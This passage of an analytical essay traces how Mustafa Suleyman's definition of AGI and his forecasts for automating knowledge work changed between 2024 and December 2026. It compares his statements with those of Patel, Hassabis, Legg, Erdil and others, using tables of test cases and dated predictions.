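His notion of the singularity had hardly changed since 2024, but his definition of AGI had become much easier to meet. He now referred to "most things" instead of "all" environments, used most people as the standard, and no longer mentioned physical labour or the ability to learn. Earlier in the same interview, he applied the learning requirement to superintelligence instead, describing it as "a general-purpose learner" that could understand a completely unfamiliar field almost at once. He had used a similar phrase for AGI in 2024.

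Patel's complaint about redefinition therefore fits what Suleyman said in 2026 better than what he said in 2024. Like Altman's circle in Heath's account, he now used "superintelligence" for part of what he had once called AGI. By then the definition of AGI mattered little to Microsoft under the contract, but Suleyman's new job gave him a reason to describe AGI as a stage on the way to something greater. He may also have found it clearer to separate doing familiar work from mastering unfamiliar work. An AI that meets his 2026 definition would not necessarily fulfil his 2024 forecast.

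### Three test cases

The differences are easier to see with particular systems. The table applies four of the definitions to three imaginary ones.

| Definition of AGI | Does all office work but cannot control a robot | Narrow product that earns $100 billion in profit | Proves major theorems but cannot learn an unfamiliar job unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, 2024 | No | No | No |
| Suleyman, 2026 | Depends on how one counts tasks | No | Only if it is already good at most other things |
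| OpenAI's charter | Depends on how one measures work | No | Only if it already outperforms people at most paid work |
| Reported profit test, 2023 | Probably | Yes, if profit is the whole test | Only if it could earn enough |

The office system is the case where Suleyman's 2024 and 2026 definitions are closest to conflicting. It fails the 2024 definition, however good it is, because that definition included physical labour. Whether it meets the 2026 definition depends on what counts as a "thing". Cooking, driving, cleaning and looking after children fill much of most people's lives, and a system without a body can do none of them. If Suleyman meant the tasks that people do at a computer for Microsoft's customers, the system passes easily. It might even reach the top of OpenAI's five-level scale, since the work of a law firm or a software company is almost entirely office work.

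A program that only designs profitable drugs could pass the reported profit test, though it would fail every definition that mentions breadth. The Information's phrase "only when" makes the profits necessary but not clearly sufficient, so OpenAI might have had to meet the charter's definition as well. The test could also exclude systems with broad abilities. If several companies built systems that could do nearly any job and competed until prices fell close to cost, it might be that none could make $100 billion, and by this measure none would have AGI.

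The theorem prover could reach a higher level on either scale without reaching a lower one. It discovers new knowledge, which Suleyman in 2026 treated as a mark of superintelligence, but if it can only do mathematics, it isn't AGI, because it isn't as good as most people at most things. Similarly, it might count as an "Innovator" on OpenAI's scale without being able to work for several days as an "Agent". If its developers had also trained it, one job at a time, to do most of what people do, it would be AGI by Suleyman's 2026 definition but not by his 2024 one, because it would still need their help with each new kind of work.

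## How the estimate stands two years later

In December 2026 it was still too early to judge Suleyman's AGI estimate right or wrong, since his figures imply a date between late 2027 and 2034. He gave no probability and named no test for AGI, so people could still dispute the result after those dates. If anyone has published a scoring of the estimate, it has attracted little notice. Critics have focused on his bolder February 2026 forecast about office work. Over the two years he brought his date for automating knowledge work forward by several years, but none of his later forecasts covers everything he included in AGI in 2024.

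Only Suleyman's claim about the GB200 could have been disproved by now. It would have been wrong if a developer had built AGI on those chips, regardless of when. No system has clearly met his 2024 definition on any hardware, but this supports him only weakly, since what is missing may be software.

### How the date for knowledge work moved

In 2024 Suleyman thought AI "could likely" perform most human knowledge work within five to ten years, or between the end of 2029 and the end of 2034. He came closest to restating the AGI estimate eleven months later, on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl. Its host, Marina Mogilko, mentioned that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman, thought AGI possible by 2030. Suleyman replied that human-level performance at "most tasks" felt "quite likely in the next five years", though he wouldn't say the same of all knowledge tasks (The Singju Post,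 2025).

That answer fits the five to seven years he had given Patel, but he was more confident in it. He called it "a fairly grounded prediction", though a year earlier he had called any categorical declaration "ungrounded". He also predicted less, giving as examples desk work such as translation, project management and marketing. He had just remarked that people used "AGI" and "superintelligence" more or less interchangeably.

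In February 2026, Suleyman shortened his estimate. He told Roula Khalaf, editor of the Financial Times, that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". *Microsoft AI CEO*, an article on The Decoder, a news site unconnected with Patel's podcast Decoder, quotes the full forecast, which is that AI would fully automate most of what lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. The fourteen months since the podcast interview would by themselves have reduced his earlier estimate of five to ten years to roughly four to nine, but his new forecast was a year and a half at most.

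He justified the new date mainly by the growth of computation. Stellar Moments' summary of the interview, *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), reports that he expected training computation to grow another thousandfold in the next three years and said that AI's ability had so far risen steadily with it. But he had believed much the same in 2024, so this probably didn't change his mind. AI's progress in programming is a likelier cause. He told Khalaf that most software engineers now used AI to produce the vast majority of their code, and in June he told Patel that AI had matched people at coding within the previous six months. He seems to have concluded that other professions would soon follow.

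Some outlets overstated his claim. The headline of *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) described AI automating "all white-collar work", and TechSpot reported that AI would replace most white-collar jobs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported more cautiously, in *Microsoft Moves Toward AI Self-Sufficiency Amid Evolving OpenAI Ties*, that AI could automate "significant portions" of white-collar workflows within 18 months.

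Suleyman did use the term AGI in the February interview, where he predicted "professional-grade AGI" on the same schedule of 12 to 18 months. Stellar Moments describes this as a system able to do most of what a professional does in a day. He expected teams of such systems, able to run large institutions, to follow in two or three years. If professional-grade AGI were AGI in his 2024 sense, this forecast would contradict his range of two to five generations, because it would put AGI before the second new chip architecture after the GB200. But professional-grade AGI excludes physical labour and need not be able to learn whatever people can learn.

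Only one of these forecasts has a defined threshold for success. In December 2025, according to Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), Suleyman expected AI agents to pass his old business test, turning $100,000 into $1 million, within two years. By February 2026, he expected them to pass it by the end of that year.

Fortune reissued Angelo's article about the office-work forecast on 16 May. Six days later, the University of Technology Sydney published a commentary (UTS, 2026) that criticized the forecast as part of the "AI hype train" and pointed out that the deadline was then only 9 to 15 months away.

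On Decoder in June, Patel read the quotation back to Suleyman and asked whether that was still his timeline. Suleyman correctly pointed out that he had said "tasks". He argued that tasks are components of a job and that automating them need not remove the job. Patel replied that Suleyman had named whole professions without distinguishing between tasks and sub-tasks, and asked again whether the practice of law would soon look totally different. Suleyman neither confirmed nor withdrew the timeline of 12 to 18 months. The tasks he now described were sending emails, putting together slides and "menial" administration, and he said automating them would free people for work that needs judgement.

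This was more a narrowing of Suleyman's claim than the reversal Okemwa (2026) described in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*. In February Suleyman had spoken of most, if not all, professional tasks, and judgement is a large part of what clients pay professionals for. His new position resembled that of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The Decoder had reported in February that Nadella expected AI to take over existing tasks while new and more demanding ones appeared.

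At a Fortune conference on 7 December 2026, Suleyman said models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 "but certainly by '28". Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, called this "slightly roomier" than the February forecast. The new forecast allows up to 16 more months and requires only "many" tasks. It also concerns performance rather than the automation predicted in February, and a model can beat people at a task for years before employers hand the task over. The word "certainly" is hard to reconcile with his 2024 warning against categorical declarations.

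| When Suleyman spoke | What AI would do | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Perform most human knowledge work | End of 2029 to end of 2034 |
| November 2025 | Match people at most tasks | By November 2030 |
| February 2026 | Fully automate most professional tasks done at a computer | February to August 2027 |
| December 2026 | Exceed people at many, if not most, digital knowledge tasks | 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

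Between the first forecast and the last, the far end of the range moved six years earlier and the near end two to three years earlier. An easier target explains some of this shift, but not most of it. Exceeding people at "many" tasks is easier than performing most knowledge work, but the February forecast had a target at least as demanding as the 2024 one and the earliest date of all.

### Superintelligence and the singularity

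In June Suleyman also told Patel that superintelligence was "just around the corner". That is hard to reconcile with what he said later in the same conversation: that human-level performance on most tasks was "still very far from superintelligence", that the field probably needed "a couple more big breakthroughs", and that language models might or might not be enough. He made the earlier remark while explaining why Microsoft could not depend on another company's models for ever, and may have used "superintelligence" loosely for whatever the next few years would bring. He was more careful when Patel asked directly about the technology. He expected three more years of large gains from computation alone and left open what would come after.

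Suleyman said the singularity was "decades away", a couple of weeks after Hassabis had said that the world was in "the foothills of the singularity". Yet Dataconomy reports that Suleyman thought AI might set its own goals and improve its own code within five to ten years. He defines the singularity mainly in terms of self-improvement, so he must expect a long interval between a system that can improve itself and one that does so at runaway speed. He did not tell Patel why he expected the delay.

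### Knowledge work

When Suleyman made his February forecast, the published evidence on professional work was modest. Angelo cited a 2025 report by Thomson Reuters, which found lawyers, accountants and auditors trying AI on limited tasks such as document review, with marginal gains in productivity. He also cited a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 to AI. All of this evidence concerns the AI of 2025, and much of it measures how firms had used the technology rather than its capabilities.

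Suleyman's best example was programming. According to Stellar Moments, he told Khalaf that engineers had moved from writing code to reviewing it, designing systems and debugging. This supports his claim about tasks, since writing code is a task, but it fits poorly with his phrase "fully automated", because people still have to direct and check the work.

On Decoder in June, Patel questioned how much companies were gaining from AI even in software engineering. He said Amazon had taken down a leaderboard of AI use because employees were cheating by using more than they needed, and he thought Uber had cut back after using up its AI allowance for the year without seeing any value. Suleyman accepted that some people had produced useless code, but had no doubt that AI had hugely benefited software engineering. His evidence was that many people told him every day how it had transformed their work,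 which is weaker evidence than METR's measurements of how long the work took.

Patel doubted that other professions would follow programming at all. He argued in June that developers can train a model to program using automatic feedback, because a computer checks code by running it. They have no such check for legal briefs, and a judge may punish a mistake severely. Suleyman answered that good code must not only run but also be easy to extend and be what the customer wanted. He added that chat has no automatic check either, yet models now conversed at a human level.

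When Patel asked how he measured that, Suleyman cited his daily briefing from an AI assistant, which he considered better than his chief of staff could produce, and the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots for advice. This is weak evidence about professional work. People can judge a summary of their own email, but a lawyer's or auditor's client often can't tell good work from bad until something goes wrong. Suleyman made a fair point that models can improve without automatic checks, but he gave no reason to think they would do so in law or accounting by 2027.

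### Learning in unfamiliar environments

Suleyman's 2024 definition of AGI required a system that could learn. In June 2026 he conceded that "we haven't really fully tested" whether AI can master a new environment from scratch. He described current agents as broad but still specific to domains such as chat or coding.

He added that people do a far wider range of things in a day, and that this was why researchers were working on "world models", which simulate how surroundings behave, and on agents that act in realistic settings. Such training could enable agents to do a much wider range of tasks, but it would not by itself meet his requirement, because a system that has practised every common task may still be unable to learn a new one.

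Open-ended research is one way to test for that ability, because it has no known answer to copy. In June, Suleyman treated it as an open question whether models could invent new knowledge or only extrapolate from existing data. According to Ray Data Co, he had for the same reason expected science to be harder for AI than his business test.

Suleyman's 2024 definition of AGI describes something closer to a new employee getting good at an unfamiliar job with practice than to a scientist making discoveries. A system could do this without being able to do research, since very few people make scientific discoveries either. It could also succeed at research and be unable to practice a trade that nobody has written much about.

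### Physical labour

Much of Suleyman's scepticism in 2024 came from robotics. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks in which they controlled a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is evidence of the generality that Suleyman asked for, because the model was built mainly for text and code. However, a 39% failure rate is far too high for paid work, and a simulated robot doesn't have to cope with worn joints or a slippery cup.

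Suleyman did not seem to expect capable household robots soon. When Mogilko asked him in November 2025 to imagine a kitchen in 2040, he thought it would "probably" contain a robot that used the same kettle and appliances as its owner. He considered this technically feasible by then but worried about reliability near hot things, children and the elderly. Mogilko chose the year, so 2040 isn't Suleyman's forecast of when such robots will first work. Still, if he had expected AI to do all human physical work by 2034, he would hardly have said "probably" about a kitchen robot in 2040. By November 2025 he may have stopped thinking of physical labour as part of AGI, as his definition of June 2026 suggests.

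### What other people expect

Some people hold that AGI already exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in 2023 by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued that the essential property is generality, and that the leading language models had it because they could attempt almost any task in words on almost any subject. On this view, later systems are improvements on an AGI that already existed. Suleyman's remarks to Patel in June count against this view. He said that current agents are domain-specific and have not shown that they can learn a new field from scratch. His 2026 standard also requires a system to be as good as most people at most things, not just able to attempt them.

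In January 2026, Elon Musk said that AGI, which Angelo describes as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, could arrive that year. Suleyman spoke to Fortune near the end of the year.

Suleyman's two DeepMind co-founders have also moved their AGI estimates closer to the present, and both define AGI by mental abilities alone. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Digg (2026) reported his provisional estimate of a 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028. Suleyman's range begins at about that date, but Legg attached a probability to it and left out manual work.

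Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026) that he expected one within two to three years, which means by late 2029 at the latest. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human could pass this test. A machine that did would easily surpass "most people" at physics, but it might still be unable to make a table, one of the examples Suleyman gave in 2024.

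The researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, six years after the latest date that Suleyman's figures allow. He was speaking in a November 2026 debate that another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Full automation is closer to Suleyman's "all" environments than to anything Legg or Hassabis described. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029.
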